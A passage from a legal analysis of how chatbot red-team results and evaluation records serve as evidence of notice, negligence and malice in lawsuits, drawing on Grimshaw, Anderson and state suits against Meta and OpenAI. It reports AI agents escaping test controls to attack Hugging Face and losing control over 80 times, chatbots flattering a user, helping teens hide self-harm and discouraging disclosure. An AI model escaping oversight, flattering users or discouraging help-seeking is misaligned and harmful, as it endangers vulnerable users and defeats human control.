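To test causation, the expert replays the boy's conversation from the evening he wrote that he wanted to tell his father. The launched version discourages him in 31 of 50 replies, and the version with the filter does so in two. In the log, he told the chatbot the next day that he had kept quiet because of its advice. But he had been having suicidal thoughts for two years, and the chatbot had given him a helpline number many times.

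The expert can tell the jury that the launched chatbot gave dangerous replies in about 11 to 19 percent of deliberately difficult conversations, and that an available filter would have prevented most of them, with a measurable downside. The expert can also say that the reply the boy received was typical of that version, and that he would very probably have received a better one with the filter. The tests cannot show whether he would then have spoken to his father, or whether that would have saved him. The parents need evidence from the log, the people who knew him and a psychiatrist to address those questions.

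## Proving what the company knew

In the invented case, the red team finished its report two months before the launch and ten months before the boy died. His parents need little more than the report's date and the names of the people who read it to prove that the developer knew the chatbot might cut a distressed teenager off from his family. They need a model snapshot, an expert and some careful statistics to use the report's 15 percent failure rate as evidence about the launched chatbot.

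Lawyers call this kind of awareness "notice." The developer's best objections to the failure rate barely weaken the report as proof of notice. The testers chose unusually hard prompts, but the company still found the danger it was looking for. The automatic grader may have made mistakes, but anyone who opened the report could read the three sample transcripts. The tested version differed a little from the launched one, but judges require less similarity when a party offers a test only to prove notice. The hearsay rule does not bar this use either.

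Test results give a company notice only of the danger the testers found, so a log full of bomb recipes would not have put it on notice of a suicide risk. The company must also have had the results before the injury. OpenAI published GPT-4o's 73.5 percent score after Adam Raine's death, so the score does not prove notice unless discovery turns up a run of the test from before he died.

### What each claim requires

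| Claim | Knowledge the plaintiff must prove | Whose knowledge counts | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect (strict liability) | None | Nobody's | More likely than not |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | The risk was known or knowable | The company's or the scientific community's | More likely than not |
| Negligence | A reasonable developer would have foreseen this kind of harm | The company's, including what reasonable care would have uncovered | More likely than not |
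| Punitive damages for malice without intent to injure | Awareness of a probable danger, and deliberate disregard of it | An officer, director or managing agent | Clear and convincing |

In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), the California Supreme Court set the rule that strict liability for failure to warn covers only known or knowable risks, and that the manufacturer may present evidence that a risk was neither. Carl Anderson, an electrician at a naval shipyard, blamed his lung disease on asbestos products he had worked near between 1941 and 1976. He argued that strict liability made the manufacturers' knowledge irrelevant. The court disagreed, reasoning that no one can warn of an unknowable risk.

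The court also explained that if a manufacturer's own tests show no danger but other scientists have found one, the manufacturer might reasonably trust its own results, give no warning, and escape liability for negligence. It would still be strictly liable for failing to warn, because users must have the chance to avoid the product or use it more carefully. On this reasoning, a perfect score on a single-prompt test is a fair defense to a negligence claim if the company reasonably relied on that test, but not to a strict liability claim if outside researchers had already shown that chatbots behave worse in long conversations.

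It is less clear how "knowable" applies when nobody had published anything. The parents would say that a risk is knowable if a week of ordinary red-teaming would have revealed it. The developer would point out that the court spoke of "generally recognized" scientific knowledge, and argue that this excludes an effect nobody had yet reported. The parents have the better argument if the red-teaming needed only existing methods. If the developer's own red team had found the problem, there is no dispute over whether the risk was knowable, because it was actually known.

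Under *Anderson*, a company's knowledge is judged as of when it made and distributed the product. That rule suits a floor tile, which leaves the factory once. But a developer runs its chatbot on its own servers and can change it or add a warning at any time, so a plaintiff can argue that a test result from after the launch but before the injury should count. Courts do not appear to have settled this for strict liability. The argument is easier in negligence, because a company that learns of a danger while still operating the product must take reasonable care in response.

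Negligence depends on foreseeability, and courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the particular person's plan. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, Law360 reported. A red-team log in which testers play users planning violence would be good evidence that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but it would not show that the company could have recognised this user among millions.

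Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that the more independently an AI system acts, the harder it becomes to trace what its makers foresaw or intended. They propose examining the system's own features instead, for example using its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. That may be useful for a system of agents that nobody tested together. But a proxy adds little when the developer has a dated report describing the dangerous behaviour, because the report is direct evidence of what people at the company foresaw.

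### Malice and the people who must have it

California Civil Code section 3294 allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that jurors must find the claimed misconduct highly probable. Malice means either an intent to injure or "despicable conduct" carried on with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. Oppression is despicable conduct that subjects a person to cruel and unjust hardship. Fraud includes concealing an important fact to take away someone's rights or otherwise injure them.

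A family might plead fraud if a system card reports a 97.0 percent pass rate and leaves out the 85 percent rate for long conversations. But the family must also prove intent, so showing that the company chose the most flattering number is not enough. Conscious disregard is the more realistic theory. It requires that the defendant was aware its conduct would *probably* have dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them.

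The failure rate matters again here because malice requires awareness that harm was probable, and one bad transcript shows only that it was possible. Suppose again that one in 1,000 real conversations resembles the red team's and that the chatbot fails in 15 percent of those. A product with ten million daily conversations would then give 1,500 dangerous replies a day. Most of those replies would injure nobody, but an executive who had read that calculation would struggle to claim that harm to some user seemed unlikely.

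The statute also limits whose state of mind counts. For ordinary notice, a junior red-teamer's discovery is normally enough, because California treats a company as knowing what its employees know and ought to pass on. But for punitive damages against a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have acted with malice, or authorised or ratified the malicious act. In *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with enough independent authority that their decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". The manager in that case, who supervised a group of convenience stores, qualified.

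A recent ruling by the Santa Barbara County Superior Court gives examples of who is and isn't a managing agent. A human resources generalist who oversaw a bank's commercial division was one, whereas a supervisor who can hire and fire but has no say over policy is not. By that test, the red-teamer who wrote "We can't ship this" is not a managing agent, but the head of safety probably is, if that person can set the release criteria or block a launch. In the Raines' case, the alleged decision-maker is the chief executive, so the Raines would easily meet the requirement if they proved that he overruled staff who wanted more testing.

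These findings also need clear and convincing evidence, according to the notes to *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California. The instruction covers trials in two phases, in which jurors hear about the company's wealth only after finding malice, oppression or fraud.

### Grimshaw v. Ford

The classic California example of test results as proof of malice is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about the Ford Pinto, a small car from the early 1970s. In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when a Ford Galaxie that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The California Court of Appeal described Ford's tests in detail.

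Ford had crash-tested prototypes and two production Pintos, partly to see whether the car would meet a proposed federal rule. Under the rule, 1972 models would have to hit a fixed barrier at 20 miles per hour without losing much fuel, and later models at 30. The Pinto failed. When a moving barrier struck prototypes at 21 miles per hour, the fuel tank moved forward and was punctured. When a production car hit a fixed barrier at the same speed, the filler neck tore and a bolt head pierced the tank. In at least one test, fuel got into the driver's compartment.

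Ford also tested modified cars. A tank with a rubber bladder inside did not leak at 21 miles per hour. A Pinto with two added structural members passed at 20, and vehicles with the tank above the rear axle passed at 31. The individual fixes cost between about $2 and $10 a car, and a package costing $15.30 would have protected the tank in a collision like this one. The tests showed both the danger and cheap ways to reduce it, much as comparing a chatbot with and without a filter would.

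The plaintiffs then had to show who had seen the results. Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that Ford's top management went ahead knowing that the tank was vulnerable and the fixes were cheap. Copp's successor admitted that the results had gone up the chain of command. One vice president, Robert Alexander, had told Copp he knew of them. Another, Harold MacDonald, chaired a meeting in April 1971, six months before Ford built the Grays' car, at which engineers presented a report that became Exhibit 125. The report recommended saving money by waiting until 1976 to add protective "flak suits" or bladders, which would have cost $4 to $8 a car. The court puts the saving at $20.9 million, but the passage it quotes from the report gives the figure as $10.9 million.

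Ford objected to a film of one crash test because the filler neck had come off in the test but not in the Grays' car. The court held that the jury could see the film, partly because it was evidence that Ford knew of the defects. The judge excluded accident statistics that Ford offered to show that Pintos burned no more often than other cars, finding them unreliable and likely to confuse the jury. Popular accounts often leave out that he also excluded the Grush-Saunby report, the cost-benefit study that later became notorious for putting a price on a human life. But he allowed Copp to testify that Ford balanced lives against savings.

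The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation, after deductions, and $125 million in punitive damages. Nobody knows how it reached the second figure. Grimshaw's lawyer had asked for $100 million. The trial judge thought Exhibit 125 might provide a rational basis for the larger sum, but would not say the jurors had used it that way. He found the award excessive because it was 44 times the compensation, and gave Grimshaw a choice between $3.5 million and a new trial on punitive damages. Grimshaw accepted the lower sum, then appealed to restore the original award. The Court of Appeal affirmed the cut, which left punitive damages at about 1.4 times the compensation. A 44-to-1 award would be even harder to defend now, since the U.S. Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio are constitutional.

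The same evidence might not succeed for AI plaintiffs today. The court read the record in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, who had won at trial. Exhibit 125 was also a plan for meeting a federal standard, and it included a note that recent tests had made moving the tank seem unnecessary. The court held that the trial judge had rightly refused Ford's request for a jury instruction requiring clear and convincing proof of malice. Section 3294 now requires that proof, along with conduct that is "despicable".

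In California, heirs who sue for wrongful death normally cannot recover punitive damages. The dead person's estate can recover them if the person survived the injury for any time, as Lilly Gray did. To recover punitive damages, a family suing over a chatbot user's suicide must therefore bring a claim on behalf of the estate and show that the chatbot injured the user before the death, for example by worsening a depression over several weeks.

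### New Mexico v. Meta

In 2026, jurors in Santa Fe heard Meta's own red-team results on a chatbot. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued the company in 2023, mainly over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. The jury was considering claims of deceptive and unconscionable trade practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026), so the state did not have to prove a product defect. Newsday (2026) described the case as exploring what Meta knew about its platforms' effects on children.

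Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified as an expert witness about a Meta report dated 6 June 2025. Meta's testers had tried a chatbot on scenarios in several categories of harm. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that it failed in 66.8 percent of those on child sexual exploitation, 63.6 percent of those on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8 percent of those on suicide and self-harm. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* explains that a failure meant a breach of Meta's own content policies, so Meta would struggle to argue that an outsider had set the standard. It is unclear how many conversations the testers ran or how hard they pressed the chatbot, so the figures are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

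Meta replied that it had never launched the product because red-teaming had revealed these problems. That is a strong answer, since an unreleased chatbot cannot have hurt any child. NYU Tandon's page describes the results as tests of Meta's "AI chatbots", without mentioning that the product was never launched. The report could still prove that Meta had notice of problems in chatbots it had already released, but only if they shared the tested product's weakness, and only for injuries after June 2025.

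The judge does not appear to have issued a written ruling on whether the results were admissible, so McCoy's testimony shows only that such evidence can reach a jury. There is also no sign that the testimony decided the case. Jurors heard weeks of other evidence about the social media platforms, including testimony that Meta knew how common the problem of predators was but failed to act against them (Yuan, 2026, *Meta's failure to prevent child sexual exploitation 'systemic'*).

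Meta's main defence was that it had disclosed the risk. Its lawyer said in opening statements that the company had "repeatedly" warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). A company that makes this argument concedes that it knew of the danger in general. The remaining question is whether its warnings were as specific as its knowledge, and internal records are the natural evidence for that.

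On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* (2026). The penalty was $375 million. The state had asked for over $2 billion, based on an estimated 208,700 monthly users under 18 (Fortune, 2026). New Mexico law allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the request is consistent with two violations per young user, and the penalty equals 75,000 violations at the maximum rate.

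In a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay $567 million into a teen mental health fund and to change how its platforms work for young users (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). The two awards total $942 million. Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objects that nuisance law should not let judges redesign services that carry speech. A $25 billion order against Meta in October came from a separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

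### From the finding to the injury

To connect a test with a death, a family has to prove five things in order: what the testers found, who received it, what those people decided, what the company released, and how the user came to harm. The Pinto plaintiffs did this. In the hypothetical chatbot case, the report went to the vice president who approved the launch, and the launch memo recommended leaving the filter out.

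| Link | Ford Pinto | Invented chatbot case | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The tank leaked at 21 miles per hour | The chatbot helped a girl hide her injuries from her mother | The test concerned a different danger |
| Recipient | Two vice presidents | The vice president who approved the launch | Nobody senior read the report |
| Decision | Ford put off the fix to save money | The vice president left the filter out | The company had a sound reason |
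| Release | Ford sold the car unfixed | The chatbot launched without the filter | Engineers fixed the problem first |
| Injury | A bolt or flange punctured the tank | The chatbot discouraged the boy from telling his father | The user came to harm in another way |

The chain in Meta's case stops at the decision because the company held the product back. In most AI cases, the hardest link to prove will be that the recipient read the report. An email shows that a report reached someone's inbox, but not that the person opened it. Meeting notes, margin comments and a document system's access logs are better evidence, and a family should request them along with the report.

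Warnings also tend to get milder as they move up a company. A tester might write, "We can't ship this." In the team's report, this becomes an elevated risk of self-harm, and in the launch memo, a known limitation that staff will monitor. The vice president can truthfully testify that they read only the memo. The company still had notice, since the tester's knowledge counts as its own. But malice is much harder to prove unless the vice president had seen the test transcripts or asked for milder wording. Saved drafts may be evidence of such a request.

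### How developers use the same records

A developer can use a thorough test record to show that it took care. If its staff tested the model in thousands of long conversations about self-harm before launch, consulted clinicians and delayed the release over bad results, jurors may find that it acted reasonably even though a user died. The record is a defense against negligence and a stronger one against malice, because a company that spends months looking for a danger does not seem indifferent to it. The record does not defeat a strict liability claim for a design defect.

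Records of repairs made before the launch are even more useful. If the red team found 60 failures in 400 conversations and only eight after retraining, the developer can argue that the first result led to the improvement. But it needs the retest to show this. In *Grimshaw*, the court recorded that the standard of care for engineers whose prototype failed was to redesign it and test it again. If the developer had only a note that someone "addressed" the problem, the family's lawyer could easily ask how it knew the fix worked.

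Under *Anderson*, state-of-the-art evidence can defeat a failure-to-warn claim if tests and published research show that nobody could have known of the risk. Justice Broussard pointed out in a separate opinion that this evidence may be irrelevant when a plaintiff relies only on consumer expectations to prove a design defect. It can also protect a company from punitive damages. In 2019, California's Court of Appeal upheld a judge's decision to throw out punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson over talcum powder. Scientists still disagreed about whether the powder caused ovarian cancer, and there was no evidence that the company had information about the danger that scientists lacked. An AI developer with an unpublished red-team log is in a weaker position than Johnson & Johnson was, because the log contains information that outside scientists lack.

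The last defence is that the company made a reasoned trade-off. A launch memo might compare the dangerous replies the filter would prevent with the harmless conversations it would interrupt, and record that clinicians feared some distressed users would stop talking. Jurors may disagree with the decision, but a good-faith judgment about which users to protect is far from conscious disregard of all of them. *Grimshaw* shows the danger of recording a trade-off between safety and money. A memo that rejects the filter because it would delay the launch by three weeks or reduce the time people spend in the app would be among the family's best exhibits.

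### When nobody ran the test

A developer that never tested its chatbot with suicidal users cannot defend itself simply by saying it knew of no problem. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an influential asbestos case under Texas law, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products in proportion to the danger. By that standard, a company whose chatbot talks to millions of teenagers should have tested how it responds to talk of self-harm, including in long conversations.

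A family can point to a developer's competitors to show what a reasonable developer would have done. The Decoder, citing a WIRED investigation, reports that Meta sent more than 45,000 test prompts to rivals' chatbots in a single round in August 2025, many of them written as if by children in crisis. Meta called this industry-standard safety testing. If that is right, a developer that ran 20 long conversations on its own product looks careless. But Meta made the claim in its own defense, Character.AI says the tests broke its terms of service, and practice in August 2025 doesn't establish what was normal in May 2024. Industry custom also doesn't settle whether a developer took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them.

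The family must also prove that the missing test would have made a difference. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), California's Court of Appeal rejected a claim that a breast implant manufacturer was liable for not running long-term tests, because nobody knew what those tests would have found. A chatbot case may be easier, because an expert with the model snapshot can run the skipped test years later. If the launched version fails 15 percent of the conversations that an ordinary red team would have tried in 2024, jurors can infer what the developer would have learned. If the developer has deleted the snapshot, the family has the same problem as the implant plaintiff.

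Ignorance helps a developer against punitive damages, since nobody can consciously disregard a danger they don't know about. The protection fails if executives avoided a test because they expected a bad result. If a safety researcher asked for two weeks to test long conversations about suicide, and an executive replied that there was no time and nobody wanted to see those numbers, that exchange could be stronger evidence of malice than a failed benchmark that no executive read.

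## Using test records in state and regulatory proceedings

Unlike a family suing over a death, a state suing under its consumer protection law usually doesn't have to connect the developer's tests with one person's injury. New Mexico skipped that step in its case against Meta. A state can win by proving that the company misled the public about safety, even if it can't show that the product hurt any particular person. The state attorney general, who brings these cases, can also demand test records before suing.

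### Subpoenas before a lawsuit

A government office may issue an investigative subpoena, which is a demand for documents or testimony, before it sues. Unlike a family, an attorney general can therefore read the red-team logs before deciding whether there is a case. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed such demands even if "nothing more than official curiosity" lies behind them. A subpoena from California's attorney general must concern a subject within the office's authority, describe the documents clearly enough, and cover only material reasonably relevant to the inquiry. If the company refuses, the attorney general must ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

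Privilege still applies, and a developer that waives it for investigators may lose it against everyone else. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a company gave federal investigators its lawyers' report on accounting problems under a confidentiality agreement. California's Court of Appeal held that shareholders suing the company could obtain the report too. Even a developer that wants to cooperate with a state therefore has a good reason to withhold its lawyers' analysis of an incident.

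California officials generally may not reveal confidential business information they obtain by subpoena, except in court proceedings and a few other situations. So a family can't count on getting this information through a public records request, but can ask the developer in discovery for copies of whatever the developer gave the state. The developer may object that the subpoena concerned a different issue. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users, and that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively". Documents from that inquiry are much more likely to help the ChatGPT families than documents about hacking.

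### Setting a safety statement against a test result

In a deception claim, the state compares what a company told the public with what it knew or did. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is unusually broad here, because the state only has to prove that the public was likely to be deceived, not that the company intended to deceive or that any customer believed the statement and lost money.

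Suppose a month after launch, the developer in the invented case tells parents on its website, "Our tests show that our chatbot keeps teens safe, even in long conversations." The state needs a dated copy of the web page and the red team's report showing a 15 percent failure rate. It also needs evidence that the launched version still had the weakness, such as a launch memo listing it as unfixed. Finally, it must persuade the judge that a reasonable parent would take the sentence to mean that the tests had gone well, and would care whether that was true.

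The objection that the testers chose unusually hard conversations is weak here because the developer's statement was about what its tests showed. The same result might prove much more or much less if the statement were different.

| Statement to parents | What the 15 percent result proves |
|---|---|
| "We care deeply about teen safety." | Almost nothing; the statement is too vague to be false |
| "Dangerous replies are rare." | Little, without evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use |
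| "Our chatbot passes 97 percent of our self-harm tests." | That a true figure may mislead, if parents would assume it covers long conversations |
| "Our chatbot never helps a teenager hide self-harm." | That the statement is false; one transcript is enough |

Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarises hospital records, over its advertised "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed in a 2024 settlement to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises.

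California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants shows how large the penalties in a state case can be. The company knew of serious complications that it left out of its brochures and instructions. The trial judge counted 275,195 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, nearly $344 million in total. In 2022 the Court of Appeal reduced the penalty to about $302 million. The state did not have to prove that the mesh had injured any particular patient.

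### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena on the 30th. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

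The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the safety of the tests themselves, whereas the families' suits concern the product. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experiments in secure environments under strict control and constant oversight, even though it knew its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that, according to the state, OpenAI had not set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its public document on managing severe risks.

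The late discovery is the state's best evidence of deception. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and another company had to tell it what its agents were doing, the promise was very probably untrue at the time. Much depends on OpenAI's exact words, since a promise of "robust" monitoring is easier to defend than one of "constant" monitoring. The state also complains that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during experiments. That is weaker evidence, because testers have to switch off a model's filters to measure the most it can do. With the filters off, OpenAI needed a secure place to run the test, which it didn't have.

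California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The admission should be easy to get into evidence because someone with authority to speak for the company presumably made it.

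The gap between the two figures doesn't prove deception by itself. A company usually has no general duty to publish every incident, so the state must find a statement that was misleading because it left out the other 53 or more, such as a claim that the 27 were a complete list. The state also needs to show that both figures count the same kind of event. OpenAI might have published only the incidents that affected other organisations, and given the state a total that included agents that broke a rule on OpenAI's own computers. A list of the incidents, with dates and consequences, would show whether the figures are comparable, but the state says OpenAI won't provide one.

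California alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, the state has received hardly any of the evaluation records that would show what happened, such as transcripts, monitoring alerts and staff messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Before accepting either account, a judge would want to know what the subpoenas asked for, when the answers were due, and why OpenAI redacted passages. Now that California has sued, it can also use ordinary discovery.

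California sued under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. The state argues that unsafe tests endanger any computer connected to the internet. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the Court of Appeal required proof that manufacturers had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing of the hazard. Under that standard, records of earlier escapes could be essential because they would show what OpenAI knew before July. The state must also show that there is still something to abate. Because the attack is over, the state relies on later discoveries of similar incidents as evidence that the danger continues.

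The state wants a court order to stop the practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each defendant would owe at most $200,000 if the judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but could owe $2.5 billion if the judge counted every misled customer and there were a million of them. The judge would decide the unfair competition claim without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury on such claims, even when the state asks for penalties.

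OpenAI had made no detailed reply in court by early December. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement to CNBC in which OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. These points could reduce a penalty or persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but they don't address whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true.

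The objection about being singled out has some support. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits four days before California's complaint, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. One of its examples is the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, but the state need not. The nonprofits may need to rely on a 2023 case about the insurer Aetna, in which the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to an unfair practice.

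California took much of its evidence from OpenAI. The count of 80 came from the company's answers to investigators, and the standard for monitoring came from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had acknowledged in a report of 26 August that its test models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The state's figures of about 1,200 agents using a message board and 700 joining the attack match those the evaluator METR published in August after an independent investigation. OpenAI will struggle to dispute these facts, so the case will probably depend on what the company had promised and whether the law required more.

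### Florida's suit and the eight suits of October

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. The complaint alleges deceptive and unfair trade practices and a public nuisance, and lists selling a product "without adequate safety testing" among the unfair practices. It draws on four kinds of testing evidence, of very uneven quality, but includes no scores from OpenAI's own self-harm benchmarks.

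Florida cites two main outside studies. In the first, Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, posed as distressed teenagers and put harmful proposals to chatbots. Florida alleges that "90% of the time" the chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. But Clark tested ten bots once each on every proposal, so the figure means that nine of ten bots agreed, and most of them were not ChatGPT. The other study is better evidence because it tested ChatGPT directly. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds, and ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. It also wrote three suicide notes for one invented girl.

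Florida also uses analyses of real conversations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chats of Allan Brooks, a user who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. These figures describe one extreme case, chosen because it went wrong. The Washington Post covered far more people when it analyzed 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no." That ratio still needs a comparison, since a chatbot that politely answers ordinary questions would also say yes much more often than no.

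To prove that OpenAI knew of the risk, Florida quotes the company's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report, which acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. The admission comes from the developer and has a clear date, but because OpenAI published it, it also makes it harder to argue that the company hid the risk. Florida's best answer is that parents read advertisements, not technical reports, and that a warning in a report doesn't correct a misleading impression created by an advertisement.

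Florida repeats the one-week allegation about GPT-4o and states it as fact. It also alleges that the Preparedness Framework required highly qualified staff and outside auditors to evaluate high-risk systems extensively. To use this requirement as proof of a broken promise, the state would have to show that GPT-4o fell into the high-risk category.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The states share outside lawyers, and large passages of the complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, while releasing one model after another with insufficient testing. They cite whistleblowers to support this allegation, and OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face as evidence that its agents are dangerous.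 Only Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests agents.

| Suit | Test results or records cited | Testing failure alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Outside tests by Clark and the Center for Countering Digital Hate; analyses of real chats; GPT-4 Technical Report | One week of testing for GPT-4o |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face; whistleblowers' accounts | Too little testing before releases; in Iowa, also unsafe tests of agents |
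| California, November 2026 | OpenAI's count of over 80 losses of control; its own framework | Insecure test environment, poor monitoring |

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the October suits by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the company also promised to keep improving the model's protections for children. However, the parental controls arrived in September 2025, so they can't make a statement from before then true.

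Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI shows that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would make test results a condition for future work rather than evidence about the past. A judge would have to decide which tests count and what score is good enough, and AI researchers don't agree on either. No court appears to have ruled on the testing allegations in any of the nine suits.

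### The preservation demand and the federal orders

On 3 August, before most of these suits were filed, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman asking OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. Several would interest any plaintiff, including every policy or procedure for keeping evaluations safe, and staff concerns, complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards in testing. The states also asked OpenAI to keep everything about its internal reviews of the July attack and about any earlier intrusion by its models.

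The letter fixes 3 August as the date after which OpenAI can't plausibly argue that it didn't foresee lawsuits over its agent tests. It is neither a subpoena nor a court order, and the states didn't ask for copies of anything. The letter helps families suing over suicides mainly where a document relevant to their case also covers agent tests, such as a general policy on monitoring tests.

The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking in internal evaluations until it could show that it could do so safely. The demand is not binding without a court order, and complying would have a drawback, since a developer that stops testing for dangerous hacking skills won't know whether its next model has them.

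Six of the 15 states sued in October, and Florida had already sued. Alabama issued its own subpoena over the attack, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August. None of the other seven states (Indiana, Missouri, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas and Utah) appears to have sued OpenAI over its tests.

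In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to young users, before and after release. It used section 6(b) of its governing statute, which lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

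The FTC does not appear to have published its findings. Such a delay is not unusual. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not report on them until September 2024. The FTC can't publish trade secrets or confidential business information, so a report would probably contain general findings and few individual test results. The companies' answers could be more useful. A family can ask the developer for its copy in discovery and compare what it told the FTC about its tests with what its engineers wrote at the time.

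### State laws on reporting and audits

Three states have passed laws that require large AI developers to report on safety even without a subpoena. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three focus mainly on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve means such as biological weapons or uncontrolled AI, so the definition doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide.

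| Law | Main duties of large developers | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of catastrophic-risk tests; report critical incidents within 15 days | Framework and summaries, with redactions; not the incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Framework, with redactions; the state can withhold trade secrets |
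| SB 315 (Illinois) | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Framework; the auditor's working papers are unlikely to be public |

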